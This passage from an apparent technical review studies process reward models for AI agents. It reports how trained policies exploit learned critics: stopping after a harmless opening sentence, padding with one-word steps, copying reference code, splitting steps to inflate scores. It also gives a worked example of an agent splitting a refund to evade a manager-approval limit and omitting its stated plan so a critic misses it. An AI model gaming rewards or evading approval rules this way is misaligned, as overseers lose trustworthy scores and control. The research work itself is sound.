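|---|---|---|
| Rephrase the steps | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Make them wordier | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Make them more concise | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| Reorder the text within a step | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| Replace the question with an unrelated one | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Change the numbers in the question | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Add an unfounded assumption | −0.78 | −0.15 |
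| Remove the question | −0.07 | −0.20 |

The first four edits leave the mathematics intact, and they rightly had almost no effect on either PRM's scores. The other four had uneven effects. For example, GPT-4o added an assumption that two unknown numbers were both greater than 20, which a good PRM should have penalized. Edits of this kind usually changed the Qwen PRM's scores a lot, but they left the scores of a substantial minority of solutions nearly unchanged. The Skywork PRM's scores changed much less on average.

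The results for unrelated questions conflict. According to the paper's text, the Skywork PRM penalises the mismatch heavily, with score changes peaking at about −0.8, while the Qwen PRM mostly fails to detect it. The paper's summary table, the source of the figures above, shows the Qwen PRM reacting more strongly. The two accounts can't both describe the typical case. The table gives the Skywork PRM a mean change of −0.20 and a standard deviation of 0.25, so at most a fifth of the solutions could have lost 0.7 or more. It remains unclear which PRM better detects that a solution answers the wrong question.

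Tiwari and colleagues conclude that these PRMs detect fluent writing rather than correct reasoning. The edits alone don't fully support this. Changing the numbers in the question doesn't affect the solution's fluency, yet it lowered the Qwen PRM's scores by 0.85 on average. Removing the question altogether lowered them by only 0.07, which suggests that this PRM's scores depend mainly on whether a solution is consistent with whatever numbers the PRM is given. An equivalent test for an agent would change the order look-up's response from £40 to £400, leave the refund at £40, and check whether the score falls.

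Tiwari and colleagues also searched for strings of tokens that would raise the scores of faulty solutions. They optimised 100 tokens on eight solutions and tried them on eight others. The mean score from the 1.5-billion-parameter Skywork PRM rose from 0.31 to 0.92. The 7-billion-parameter version's mean rose only from 0.32 to 0.38, and the Qwen PRM's fell slightly. Although the Qwen PRM resisted this attack, a policy later trained on its scores soon found another way to get the maximum.

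### Progress that the agent undoes

An agent can also reverse its own progress, for example by issuing a refund and then cancelling it. *PartHackBench* (Yang, Xie and Xiong, 2026) tested whether scoring methods give credit for this, using a small simulated environment with 18 test tasks. The scores measured partial completion of whole attempts rather than individual steps.

The test for each task started with an honest attempt that met some of the goals. A language model then tried to write a higher-scoring second attempt in which the agent had met exactly the same goals by the end. Any extra score must therefore come from something other than progress. The model produced a suitable second attempt for 15 tasks.

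A rule that credits the most progress reached at any point scored the second attempts 0.252 higher on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. A DeepSeek model prompted to judge partial completion scored them only 0.022 higher, and a Gemini judge that first wrote a checklist from the task instructions scored them 0.017 higher.

Those attempts came from a search against the first rule. When Yang and colleagues repeated the search against each judge separately, the average gains rose to 0.069 and 0.048. Each search had only three tries per task, far fewer than a policy gets in training, so these figures probably understate what a policy could learn to exploit.

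In a second test, the agent undid one of the goals that an honest attempt had met, which should lower the score. The rule based on past progress can't detect this, so it missed all 14 cases. The DeepSeek judge lowered its score in 10 cases and the Gemini judge in 12. Checking the environment's final state necessarily caught all 14, because the benchmark defines progress by that state.

### Whether test scores predict training results

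The clearest evidence that a judge with a better test score can produce a worse policy comes from creative writing. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained some judges to reason before choosing the better of two stories and others to give only a verdict. At every size from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, the reasoning judges were more accurate on a fixed set of human-written stories. But policies trained on the verdict-only judges' choices were better in seven of eight matched comparisons.

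Training a reasoning judge for longer could raise its accuracy on a fixed test while making it less useful for training a policy. A possible reason is that the test used human stories, whereas during policy training the judge compared two stories from a policy that kept changing.

Reasoning may not have caused these results, because the two kinds of judge were also trained differently. Raychev and colleagues measured a policy's quality by a larger model's preference, and a limited follow-up with a different model was inconclusive. They also studied single pieces of writing, with no tools or step scores.

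Tests of general reward models support the same conclusion. *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that accuracy on its benchmark was a good guide for best-of-N sampling, and was necessary but not sufficient for success in training. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), accuracy on examples from the policy's own training prompts predicted the trained policy's quality much better than accuracy on RewardBench 2, which correlated negatively with that quality. For an agent, this would favour test cases from the environment in which the policy will train. Step scores can also make a policy worse. In *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), a policy trained on one supervised mathematics PRM ended with lower average accuracy than it had at the start.

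Wan and colleagues used three fixed benchmarks to compare how accurately three systems judge an agent's whole attempts. Their own system, SeekJudge, was the most accurate, followed by CUAJudge and then OS-Themis. They then used each system's judgments to train two policies on desktop tasks.

| Source of the reward | UI-TARS-1.5-7B, test success | Qwen3-VL-8B, test success |
|---|---|---|
| SeekJudge | 28.0% | 31.6% |
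| CUAJudge | 24.5% | 25.1% |
| OS-Themis | 22.5% | 25.6% |

SeekJudge, the most accurate judge, also trained the best policy in both cases. The order of the other two judges changed between the two policies, but the gaps between them are small enough to be noise, since repeated runs in a single domain typically differed by about two points. Accuracy may not be the only reason for SeekJudge's lead, because SeekJudge gave the policies a graded reward that included step scores, while the other two gave only a pass or a fail.

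## Errors that show only across several steps

Suppose the agent at the shop's European branch may refund a customer at most €100 without a manager's approval. A customer reports that a €120 food mixer arrived broken. The agent refunds €60, exchanges a few messages with the customer, and then refunds another €60. Each payment is below the limit, so a critic that checks them one at a time has no reason to flag either, but the €120 total breaks the rule. This is a *cross-step error*, meaning that the steps are wrong in combination although none is wrong when read alone.

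### What a critic has to see

The table sorts errors by the information a critic needs to detect them, in addition to the task description and the shop's rules.

| What the critic must see | Example | Earliest point of detection |
|---|---|---|
| The action alone | A refund request without an order number | Before the payment |
| The prefix | The second €60 refund to the same customer | Before the second payment |
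| Later steps | The first €60 refund, when it turns out to be half of a split | When the agent requests the second payment |
| Facts outside the record | A €60 refund to a customer who received €60 in cash at a shop counter yesterday | When someone checks the shop's accounts |

The split refund appears twice because a critic can compare the second payment with the first, but has nothing to compare the first with. The cash refund conflicts with the outside world rather than with another step, so it isn't strictly a cross-step error. It poses a similar problem, though, because nothing in the trajectory looks wrong.

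### Why the action alone is not enough

A critic that takes only the action as input must give identical actions the same score. Both payments in the example are the same call, a €60 refund to the same customer, but the first is within the limit and the second exceeds it. Suppose one in ten of the €60 refunds in the critic's training data took a customer over the limit. The critic can then do no better than score every €60 refund at 0.9. Paying twice leaves the mean and the minimum at 0.9 and raises the sum to 1.8. The product falls to 0.81, but it would fall just as much after a legitimate step with the same score.

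A lower limit on each payment doesn't solve the problem. To keep *n* payments within €100 in total, the critic would have to reject any payment above €100/*n*. For an agent with 15 turns, that limit is €6.67, which would rule out almost every legitimate refund.

Repeated failures raise the same problem. Fan and colleagues typically assign 0 to a reasonable call that fails and −1 to a repeat of that call. The two calls can be identical, so a critic needs the earlier steps to label both correctly.

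Most PRMs for agents receive the prefix, so in principle they can detect a split refund. The PRM has to recognise that both payments went to the same person, add them up, and apply a limit that may appear many turns earlier. But a PRM may not use all the information it receives. Xia and colleagues' reward model, for example, chose among attempts almost as well without the tools' responses as with them.

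First errors in τ²-Bench tend to come late, and about 90% of failed attempts have at least eight agent steps, so a critic may have to search a long history for the rule or request that an action conflicts with. But a late error is only indirect evidence of a cross-step error, because a late mistake can also be obvious from the action alone. Fan and colleagues don't report how many of their −1 labels depend on the prefix.

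### When the right label depends on what happens next

Suppose that after the first €60 payment, the policy asks a manager to approve the rest in seven attempts out of ten and pays another €60 without asking in the other three. The first payment is part of a violation only in those three attempts. If the prefix is the same in all ten, a critic has to give the first payment the same score every time. A score of 0.7 would accurately estimate how often the attempt stays within the rules, but neither "correct" nor "incorrect" would fit all ten attempts. The estimate also goes out of date if training changes how often the policy splits refunds.

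The agent's reasoning may reveal the plan in advance, for instance by stating that two smaller payments will avoid the need for approval. The prefix then contains the evidence after all. A policy that trains against such a critic could learn to leave out the sentence and still split the refund. (Some training methods aim to remove the incentive for such multi-step plans rather than to detect them.)

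A labelling scheme can avoid the problem with a fixed rule. Under Fan and colleagues' rule against hindsight, the first payment would get +1 and the second −1. But their instructions make an exception for false statements, which may get 0 if no later step relies on them and get −1 otherwise. The label for a misstated delivery date therefore depends on whether a later step uses that date.

The same difficulty affects neutral steps, roughly 5% of those in AgentProcessBench, because their value often becomes clear only later. Fan and colleagues report that critics have trouble distinguishing acceptable exploration (scored 0) from redundant attempts (−1) and from exhaustive searching that the task requires (+1). A third search for a missing order could be any of these, depending partly on where else the order might be.

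### Carrying an error forward

The labelling rule in AgentProcessBench accounts for one relation between steps by carrying a −1 over to later steps that depend on the mistake. Suppose an agent looks up the wrong order at step 3 of a ten-step attempt and never notices. If the critic judges each step separately, the other nine may all pass, for a score of 90%. Under the carry-over rule, only the first two steps count as correct, and the score is 20%. An attempt that makes a mistake at step 3 and corrects it at step 4 would score 90% under both rules, so only the carry-over rule distinguishes it from the first attempt.

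The table gives the percentage of GAIA tasks solved when Fan and colleagues' critics used the two-stage method, with and without carry-over, to choose among eight attempts. The last column repeats the outcome-only results for comparison.

| Critic | With carry-over | Each step judged separately | Outcome verdict only |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | 64.2 | 50.9 | 56.6 |
| Gemini-3-Flash-Preview | 58.5 | 52.8 | 56.6 |
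| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 49.1 | 52.8 | 47.2 |

Without the carry-over rule, the three critics scored within one task of each other. The two stronger critics did worse with labels that judged each step separately than with no step labels. Their advantage therefore seems to come from tracing the consequences of a mistake.

With only about 53 tasks, the smaller changes could be due to chance. The drop for DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking is less likely to be chance, but it is one result on one benchmark.

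### Errors that raise no exception

Agents that analyse data make many errors that a critic can't detect by reading. In *Rewarding the Scientific Process*, Qiu, Du and colleagues (2026) studied agents that write code, run it and read the output. They use the term *silent error* for a fault in which the code runs without an exception but produces a wrong result. In one case, the agent was asked to map deforestation around proposed roads. It reported that it had drawn a 5.5 km risk zone in pink and saved the image, and the program's output confirmed the save. The zone was missing from the image, but the PRM marked the step as correct. The critic would have had to look at the image to detect the error, because neither the success message nor the agent's account revealed it.

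Existing PRMs also made the opposite mistake, often scoring recoverable errors as if they were fatal. For example, an agent that has never opened a data file may guess a column name, get an error message, and use the message to find the right name. Qiu and colleagues found this by testing PRMs on such steps from attempts that ended with a correct answer. A search guided by those scores would drop attempts that were about to recover.

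To address both problems, Qiu and colleagues built DataPRM, a critic with 4 billion parameters. It reads the prefix, the current step, and its own earlier scores and explanations. It can then run code over several rounds to inspect the data, and use other models to query documents and images. It scores a sound step 1, a mistake that the agent can correct 0.5, and a mistake that leads to a dead end 0. Judging whether a mistake is correctable requires predicting later steps, so the labels include that uncertainty.

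DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote the final labels for more than 7,000 training examples, using error categories that people had checked. In a manual check of 100 labels, 86% were right.

The researchers then had various critics choose among several attempts by a 235-billion-parameter policy at DABStep, a data-analysis benchmark. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved.

| Method of choosing | Best of 4 | Best of 16 |
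|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 34.7 | 38.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 29.6 | 24.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 30.2 | 29.1 |
| GenPRM (32 billion parameters) | 32.7 | 34.2 |
| The policy judging its own attempts | 35.6 | 39.8 |
| DataPRM | 37.1 | 40.9 |

The two Qwen PRMs, built for mathematics, did worse with 16 candidates than with four. A larger set is more likely to contain a correct attempt, but it also gives the PRM more wrong attempts to overrate. The policy didn't train on these scores, so selection alone can favour errors that a PRM misses.

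DataPRM did best, but running code explains only part of its lead. The counts here assume a test of 450 tasks, which fits the reported percentages. With 16 candidates, a version that only read and reasoned solved 175 tasks, a version that could run code once solved 179, and the full DataPRM solved 184. With four candidates, access to the environment made a larger difference, raising the total from 152 to 163. Extra rounds of reasoning without that access added almost nothing. These results support the claim that a critic benefits from checking facts outside the record, though the benefit was modest on this benchmark.

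The checks also require more computation. DataPRM used about 21,500 tokens per sample, three times as many as GenPRM. A critic for the refund agent could make a similar check by looking up all recent payments to the customer, provided it has read-only access to the shop's accounts. It would then catch the cash refund at the counter, which it could not find by rereading the conversation.

### Finding the step that caused a failure

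In another test of whether critics can relate steps to each other, a model is given a complete failed attempt and must identify the step that caused the failure. Researchers call this *failure attribution*. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Who&When benchmark for this task. It contains 184 failures from 127 systems of cooperating language-model agents, on tasks from GAIA and another benchmark of web research.

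They define a mistake as *decisive* if correcting it, and adjusting the later actions to match, would turn the failure into a success. When an attempt has several decisive mistakes, the earliest one gets the label. In the split refund, the agent could have stayed within the rules by asking for approval instead of making either payment. The label therefore goes to the first payment, if the annotator counts it as a mistake. Given the same facts, Fan and colleagues' rule against hindsight would place the error at the second payment.

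People find the task hard too. Three experts spent 84 hours on the annotations, or about 27 minutes per failure, and were unsure of 15% to 30% of their initial answers. Often several agents had made mistakes, and the experts had to decide which mistake was the most serious.

Zhang and colleagues tried three ways of asking a model for the answer, and each has a different weakness with cross-step errors:

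- **All at once:** the model receives the complete log. It has all the recorded evidence, but it has to find the relevant steps in a long text.
- **Step by step:** the model reads the log in order and stops at the first step it considers a mistake. It can't use later steps to reconsider an earlier one.
- **Binary search:** the model decides which half of the log contains the mistake, receives only that half, and repeats the process. If the two payments fall in different halves, the model soon loses sight of one of them.

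The highest accuracy was 53.5% for naming the responsible agent but only 14.2% for naming the exact step. On the one system that experts had designed by hand, the best method found the right step in 8.77% of cases. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) points out that an agent may act many times, so a model can name the right agent but the wrong step. This partly explains why accuracy is higher for agents than for steps.

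These results come from models available in early 2025, and newer critics are probably better. The best first-error accuracy on AgentProcessBench was 65.8%, though that benchmark includes attempts without errors and tests for the first error rather than the decisive one. But long attempts remain difficult. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (October 2026) still describes language-model judges as potentially unreliable on long trajectories, and decisive-step labels as costly and often ambiguous.

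A newer benchmark, Who&When Pro, reduces the ambiguity by creating failures deliberately. According to *ReCast* (2026), the benchmark's developers inserted an error into a successful attempt and kept the result only if the attempt then failed. This produced 12,326 failures with known causes. But an inserted error is usually easier to define than a conflict between two steps that are each acceptable on their own, so the method may underrepresent cases like the split refund. *DeFA* (2026) also notes that some attempts in the benchmark have more than one acceptable answer.

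*DeFA* also reports how often a model's answer falls within one or three steps of the correct one. A near miss can help a developer looking for a fault, who will read the surrounding steps anyway. It is less useful as a training signal. If the critic assigns the penalty for the second refund to the friendly message just before it, the policy learns to avoid the message.

### Would reading the whole trajectory solve the problem?

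Developers could give the critic the complete trajectory, so that it can add up both payments and reconsider the first in light of the second. This helps with finished attempts, including those used in training, since the policy updates only after an attempt ends. It doesn't help with facts outside the record, and it depends on the critic reading long trajectories accurately.

Evidence from computer-using agents suggests that critics often miss errors that show only across several steps. *OSReward* tested 27 models as judges of whether an agent had completed its task. By default, each judge received the text of every step and the last five screenshots. The best judge, Claude Opus 4.8, judged 89.7% of attempts correctly. On a subset of 284 hard cases, its accuracy fell to 69.7%, which a judge could have matched by rejecting every attempt. Its verdicts were still informative, because it recognised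 about 70% of both the successes and the failures. The average judge scored 52% on these cases.

In *OSReward*, two thirds of the judges' errors came from accepting an incomplete task. The judges relied heavily on the agent's account. Removing the text of the agent's reasoning and actions changed 22.7% of their verdicts, while changing which screenshots they saw changed only 5% to 7%. Such a judge might well accept a closing message saying that the agent had refunded €120 "within the rules". But *OSReward* measures verdicts on whole attempts, so it doesn't show how often judges miss a conflict between particular steps.

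Better models may have less trouble with long trajectories. Gemini-3-Flash-Preview's accuracy fell much less on the longest trajectories in AgentProcessBench when it reasoned at length before answering. But in *OSReward*, extra reasoning helped weak judges by only a few points and the best ones hardly at all.

A correct verdict on a whole trajectory also doesn't solve the credit assignment problem, because it doesn't identify which steps helped or hurt. Ma and colleagues addressed this by having a judge read each trajectory in full and label every tool call separately.

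Even so, Ma and colleagues list very long trajectories as an unsolved problem for their reward model, TRM. They cut trajectories to a moderate length, partly to limit the judge's bias, and allowed their policies at most five searches or three programs per task in the main experiments. They trained TRM on sequences of up to 8,192 tokens, which a customer-service conversation with long tool responses could exceed. If the developer cuts the record between the two payments, the critic's input contains one acceptable €60 refund and no sign of a violation.

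At run time, a critic that approves actions before the agent carries them out has to decide on the first €60 refund before any later steps exist. It can still block the second payment if it keeps track of the first. But some multi-step errors become clear only after the last irreversible action. Suppose the agent pays a full refund and the customer then mentions that the mixer came from another shop. A critic that reads the whole trajectory can trace the failure to the agent not checking the order, but only after the refund has been paid.

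## Training runs in which the policy exploits the learned score

A policy trained on a critic's scores can earn reward from any fault the critic misses. The clearest example with an agent is in Choudhury's experiments in ALFWorld, a text game about household chores. Most of the other evidence comes from mathematics, where some cases are more extreme.

### An agent whose scores rose as its success fell

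Choudhury trained a PRM on 10,000 rollouts, then trained a policy on its scores and followed two measures: the policy's success rate and the PRM's score on validation data. Both rose at first. After 400 training steps, the success rate began to fall, from 82% to 70%, while the score kept rising. (A training step is one update of the policy, not a turn of the agent.)

His two evaluation sets contain 134 and 139 games, so a 12-point fall means 16 or 17 games. That is more than chance would usually produce, although measuring from the top of a noisy curve exaggerates the fall. A developer who followed only the PRM's score would have kept training and ended up with a worse agent.

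Choudhury names two possible causes. The policy may drift too far from the behaviour in the PRM's training data, or the PRM may have too few rollouts to learn from. Liu and colleagues similarly attribute reward hacking with reasoning PRMs to noisy scores and perhaps to a shortage of step labels.

Choudhury compared PRMs trained on 10,000 and 70,000 rollouts to test the effect of the amount of data. He reports success rates for the larger number but no curve of step scores, so the comparison doesn't show whether more rollouts would have kept step scores in line with success rates. With 70,000 rollouts, the policy reached a 73.9% success rate after one round of training, below the 82% peak of the run with 10,000, but the two runs probably also differed in something else, such as the round of training.

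He also looked for a warning sign that wouldn't require measuring success. He trained several PRMs on separate parts of the data and tracked all their scores. Models with different training data should make different mistakes, so if the policy were exploiting one model's mistake, the others should give it lower scores. But all the scores rose. One likely reason is that every PRM learned from the same pool of rollouts, which contained few examples of what the new policy was doing. Splitting the data also left each PRM with fewer rollouts.

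Choudhury leaves open how to detect the problem without measuring success, which he considers difficult at scale. In ALFWorld, the game reports whether the agent finished the chore, but for a refund agent, someone would have to check the payments.

The two curves don't show how the policy earned its extra score. It may have learned to write actions that the PRM overrates. Or its actions may have improved in states like those in the validation data but led it into unfamiliar states where it did badly. Examples of the failed games would help distinguish these explanations. The result also comes from one text game and one small policy (3 billion parameters), so it doesn't show whether or when a larger model would reach the same point.

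### Full marks for an empty answer

In a harsher test, Tiwari and colleagues used GRPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on mathematics problems from AIME 2024, a competition for strong school students. The only reward was a PRM's score, with no check on whether the final answers were right.

They did this with a Skywork PRM, which estimates the chance of success, and the Qwen PRM, which looks for the first mistake. As in their editing tests, the reward was the Skywork PRM's score for the last step or the Qwen PRM's lowest step score.

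| PRM | Reward during training | Accuracy during training |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 1.5 billion parameters | Rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8 | Stayed near zero, with a peak of 3–4% |
| Qwen, 7 billion parameters | Reached 1.0 within 100 training steps | Fell to 0% |

The AIME has 30 problems a year, so an accuracy of 3.3% means one problem solved. If the Skywork PRM's estimates had been accurate, a reward of 0.8 would have meant that about four fifths of the solutions were right.

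With the Qwen PRM, the policy ended up giving the same answer to every problem: "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." The sentence contains no mistake, so a PRM that scores steps on correctness has no basis for marking it down. Adding any mathematics could only have lowered the reward, because the lowest step score determined it. A score based on progress would have been about 0 for this sentence.

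GRPO then makes such a collapse hard to escape, because the policy learns nothing from a group of identical answers.

The Qwen PRM scored far higher on ProcessBench, a common measure of PRM quality, than PRMs trained on human labels or plain rollout labels. It also resisted gradient-based attacks, which search for tokens that raise the score a PRM assigns, but the policy still exploited it during training.

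*Stop Summation* (2025) describes a similar collapse in other mathematics runs. A PRM normally scores each step using only the text so far, so its score can't reflect that nothing will follow. In those runs, the PRM gave high rewards to meaningless steps with no solution after them. One run, with a 7-billion-parameter policy and doubled step rewards, collapsed at training step 365, and both reward and accuracy dropped sharply. The falling reward would have alerted a developer, whereas in Choudhury's run the reward kept rising.

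The refund agent could do something similar by writing "I'll look into that for you" and ending the conversation. Fan and colleagues' labelling scheme gives an opening greeting +1, which is sensible when the agent goes on to look up the order. But if a PRM learns that label and the developer rewards the mean or minimum step score, the agent can get the maximum reward by stopping after the greeting.

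### How much of the higher score was style

The policy trained on the Skywork PRM kept writing solutions, which became more elaborate but remained wrong. Its scores could still have risen because its reasoning improved without reaching the right answer, so Tiwari and colleagues tried to separate the effect of the reasoning from that of the wording. They reworded the trained policy's solutions to AIME 2025 problems, which it hadn't trained on, without changing the mathematics, and scored them again.

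| Solutions | Mean score from the Skywork PRM |
|---|---|
| Policy before training | 0.246 |
| Policy after training | 0.641 |
| Policy after training, reworded | 0.472 |

Training raised the mean score by 0.641 − 0.246 = 0.395. Rewording then lowered it by 0.641 − 0.472 = 0.169. The share of the gain that depended on wording was therefore

0.169 / 0.395 = 43%

Rewording ordinary solutions had hardly changed the scores of a larger Skywork PRM. The policy had evidently moved towards phrasing that is rare in ordinary solutions and that the PRM overrates.

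The 43% figure is uncertain because the comparison doesn't include reworded solutions from the untrained policy. If rewording lowers any solution's score by 0.02, as it did on average for the larger Skywork PRM, only 0.149 of the drop is specific to the trained policy and the share falls to 38%.

The other 57% of the gain may not reflect better reasoning either, because rewording leaves the number of steps, the choice of method and the final answer unchanged, and a policy can use any of these to raise its score without solving more problems. Tiwari and colleagues call this part of the gain the content component, which is safer than calling it improvement.

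### Were the problems too hard?

A reasonable objection to the Skywork run is that the policy could solve almost no AIME problems at the start, so its accuracy had almost no room to fall and would have risen slowly even with a perfect reward.

Results from much stronger models support this. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's report on its reasoning model of that name, gives accuracies on AIME 2024 of 9.3% for GPT-4o and 7.9% for a 7-billion-parameter model built for mathematics. The company also tried reinforcement learning on models with 7 and 16 billion parameters early in the project and found no meaningful improvement on the AIME. (In a separate run, a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model did reach 22.3%, so a small model can improve under the right conditions.)

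The Skywork run shows that the PRM's scores became far too high, but low accuracy alone can't show that the policy's reasoning failed to improve. The policy may have completed more steps correctly on problems it still couldn't finish. Human labels for steps from before and after training would test this more directly.

The objection doesn't apply to the one-sentence answers. The policy stopped attempting the problems and only promised to solve them, yet its reward rose to the maximum. A lack of ability can't explain why these promises scored the same as flawless solutions.

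Task difficulty may also contribute. *Kevin* (2025) describes training language models over several turns to write kernels, small programs for graphics chips. The reward came from checks on the code, not from a learned step critic. A 7-billion-parameter model often copied the reference program it was supposed to improve on, or called it from its own code. When a model can't write a correct kernel, these shortcuts may be the only attempts that receive any reward, in which case normalising rewards within a group of attempts reinforces them strongly.

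Under GRPO, a lone exploit on a hard problem can get nearly four times the advantage of an ordinary success on a moderate one. If one of 16 attempts earns a reward of 1 by cheating and the others earn 0, the mean is 0.0625, the standard deviation is 0.242, and the cheating attempt gets an advantage of +3.9. If eight of the 16 attempts succeed, each success gets an advantage of only +1. In *Kevin*, switching to a 32-billion-parameter model reduced the cheating but didn't end it. The larger model sometimes rewrote only the simple operations and left the ones worth optimising to the existing library.

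### An earlier run on easier problems

The objection about difficulty applies much less to an experiment by Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024). In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy that could already solve about a quarter of the problems in MATH. They labelled their PRM's training data with Math-Shepherd's hard rule, using eight continuations per step. Unlike Choudhury and Tiwari and colleagues, they also rewarded correct final answers, weighting a correct answer five times as heavily as a perfect step score.

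| Reward | Passes through the training data | Accuracy on MATH |
|---|---|---|
| None (policy before training) | 0 | 24.90% |
| Correct answers only | 5 | 30.58% |
| Correct answers and step scores | 1 | 11.16% |
| Correct answers and normalised step scores | 2 | 29.66% |
| Correct answers and normalised step scores | 5 | 12.36% |

Adding the step scores cut the policy's accuracy by more than half within one pass, and accuracy kept falling after that. Because this policy started with substantial ability, the fall is stronger evidence of harm than the flat line in the Skywork run. It also shows that rewarding correct answers isn't enough if the policy can get more reward in other ways.

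The policy had learned to pad its solutions with short, pointless steps, and eventually with single words and emoji. In one example, the task was to find the tenth term of a sequence. The policy wrote a series of headings with no working, and the PRM gave 0.98 to "Understand pattern" and 0.93 to "Solve". These headings contain nothing false, like the opening sentence that the Qwen PRM scored highly. The PRM also gave small positive scores to later one-word steps such as "ready", so each repetition raised the total slightly.

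Normalising the scores, as in *DeepSeekMath*, delayed the collapse but didn't prevent it. After two passes, the policy's accuracy was within a point of what it reached when only correct answers were rewarded, so step scores would have seemed roughly harmless if the experiment had stopped there. Successes reported elsewhere may likewise come from runs that ended before the policy found an exploit.

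Gao and colleagues point out that reward models that do well in best-of-N selection can still make training worse. Selection chooses among solutions the policy already produces, and those seldom contain a long series of one-word steps.

*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) notes that policies trained on step-by-step rewards often repeat early steps that they have learned will earn partial credit. The paper instructs its step critic to flag reasoning that loops, and deducts 0.3 from a flagged solution unless it reaches the right answer.

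### Why DeepSeek left PRMs out

Developers of large models say little in public about step rewards they tried and dropped, but *DeepSeek-R1* is an exception. For mathematics, code and logic, DeepSeek rewarded its model using fixed rules, such as comparing a final answer with the known one or running a program against test cases. It used no learned reward model for these tasks, whether for steps or outcomes, because it had found that policies exploit such models during large-scale reinforcement learning.

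In a section on unsuccessful attempts, the report gives three reasons for abandoning PRMs:

- It is hard to define a step in general reasoning.
- It is hard to determine whether an intermediate step is correct. Labels from models may not be good enough, and labels from people don't scale.
- A PRM "inevitably leads to reward hacking", and retraining it takes more computing and complicates the whole process.

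Not all of these reasons apply to agents. Defining a step is easier because each turn has a clear beginning and end. Judging a step is at least as hard, since it may depend on a shop's rules or on facts outside the record. Retraining probably takes more resources because new rollouts have to run in an environment that developers can reset.

"Inevitably" is stronger than the published evidence. The report gives no training curves for the abandoned PRMs, and it supports the claim by citing earlier work by Leo Gao, Schulman and Hilton on reward models that score whole responses. It also says that its failures don't prove the approach can't work. A year earlier, the same company's *DeepSeekMath* had reported a benefit from step scores with a much smaller policy.

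Scale may explain the change of view. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, the version that used only reinforcement learning, for 10,400 steps. The Qwen PRM failed within 100 steps and Choudhury's within about 400. Steps in different runs aren't directly comparable, since they process different amounts of data, but a longer run gives a policy more chances to find a weakness in the reward model.

The company did use learned reward models for qualities such as helpfulness, where fixed rules weren't available. It used these preference-based rewards only for the last 400 of the 1,700 training steps in the final stage, because it had found that longer exposure could lead to reward hacking. These models scored whole responses rather than individual steps, but the precaution is consistent with the company's stated reason for leaving PRMs out.

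*DeepSeek-R1* is more positive about using PRMs without training on them, and describes them as good at reranking a model's best answers and guiding a search. It concludes that their benefits in large-scale reinforcement learning were small compared with the extra computing they required. That judgement takes into account computing as well as hacking, and a developer with no reliable way to check outcomes might weigh it differently.

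### Agents in 2026

Direct evidence from agents remains thin, and Choudhury's run still seems to be the clearest published case.

The closest recent case uses a learned reward for the final result. *SWE-World* (2026) describes a way to train coding agents without running their code in real software environments. A reward model classifies the agent's submitted solution as correct or incorrect. One version generates written reasoning before its verdict, and another outputs only the verdict.

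With the version of the reward model that gave only a decision, the agent's attempts became drastically shorter after training step 20, because the policy had learned to submit short, invalid solutions that the reward model accepted. With the version that reasoned first, the reward rose steadily and the attempts shortened only gradually. The paper treats this as a sign of healthy training. That may be right, but a rising learned reward is weak evidence for it, since the reward also rose throughout the decline in Choudhury's run.

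The collapse is relevant to PRMs because the policy was a multi-turn coding agent and found the fault early. The collapse doesn't show how a critic that scored each turn would have behaved. Such a critic might have penalised the agent for submitting a fix before reading the code, or it might have approved a few harmless opening turns followed by a confident submission.

Ma and colleagues' policy made extra searches when its step scores measured only the quality of each query, which may be a milder sign of hacking. They weren't testing for hacking, though, and accuracy fell by less than two points, which could have other causes.

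Cases are scarce partly because many coding agents don't train on learned step scores. According to *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026), systems that train coding agents on the results of running their code still mostly give one reward for the whole trajectory. A policy trained this way can exploit weak tests, but it has no PRM to exploit.

*Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that operate websites and apps through a graphical user interface (GUI), reports that leading systems increasingly base their rewards on changes that a program can check, such as a new web address, a completed form or an updated database. It also warns that overly dense rewards provoke reward hacking. This warning is a general statement about reward design, and is weaker evidence than a training run that measures both the step scores and the success rate.

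Other developers are still adding step scores. *Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents* (2026) divides a trajectory into groups of actions that serve the same subgoal, scores both the actions and the groups, and adds the result to GRPO's outcome-based advantage. It reports that this helps training. Scoring an action together with its group could reduce the reward for some empty steps, because a harmless action should score lower when its group achieves nothing. It could also spread one mistaken judgement over several actions.

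*SWE-TRACE* (2026) trains coding agents with rewards from running the code and from a PRM that scores their work against a written rubric. It then uses the same PRM to choose among the agent's candidate actions at run time. This avoids training a second critic, but it also removes a possible safeguard. If training has taught the policy to produce actions that the PRM overrates, the PRM will tend to pick those actions at run time too.

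## Training runs in which the policy exploits how scores are counted

In the runs by Choudhury and by Tiwari and colleagues, the policy earned reward from steps that the critic overrated. A policy can also increase its reward even when every step score is correct. Most rules for aggregating step scores are sensitive to how many steps an attempt contains or how much work each step covers, and the policy can often control both.

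### Splitting and merging

Suppose an attempt has three correct steps followed by a wrong one, and the critic scores each correct step 1 and each wrong step 0. The policy can present the same work in several ways.

| Way of dividing the attempt | Correct steps | Mean | Sum | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four steps | 3 of 4 | 0.75 | 3 | 0 |
| Each correct step split in three | 9 of 10 | 0.90 | 9 | 0 |
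| Everything merged into one step, which the critic accepts | 1 of 1 | 1.00 | 1 | 1 |

Splitting correct steps raises the mean score even though the critic judges every step correctly and the mistake remains. If the policy split each correct step into 33 parts, the mean would be 0.99. Merging steps raises the mean further, but in this example only if the critic overlooks the mistake inside the longer step.

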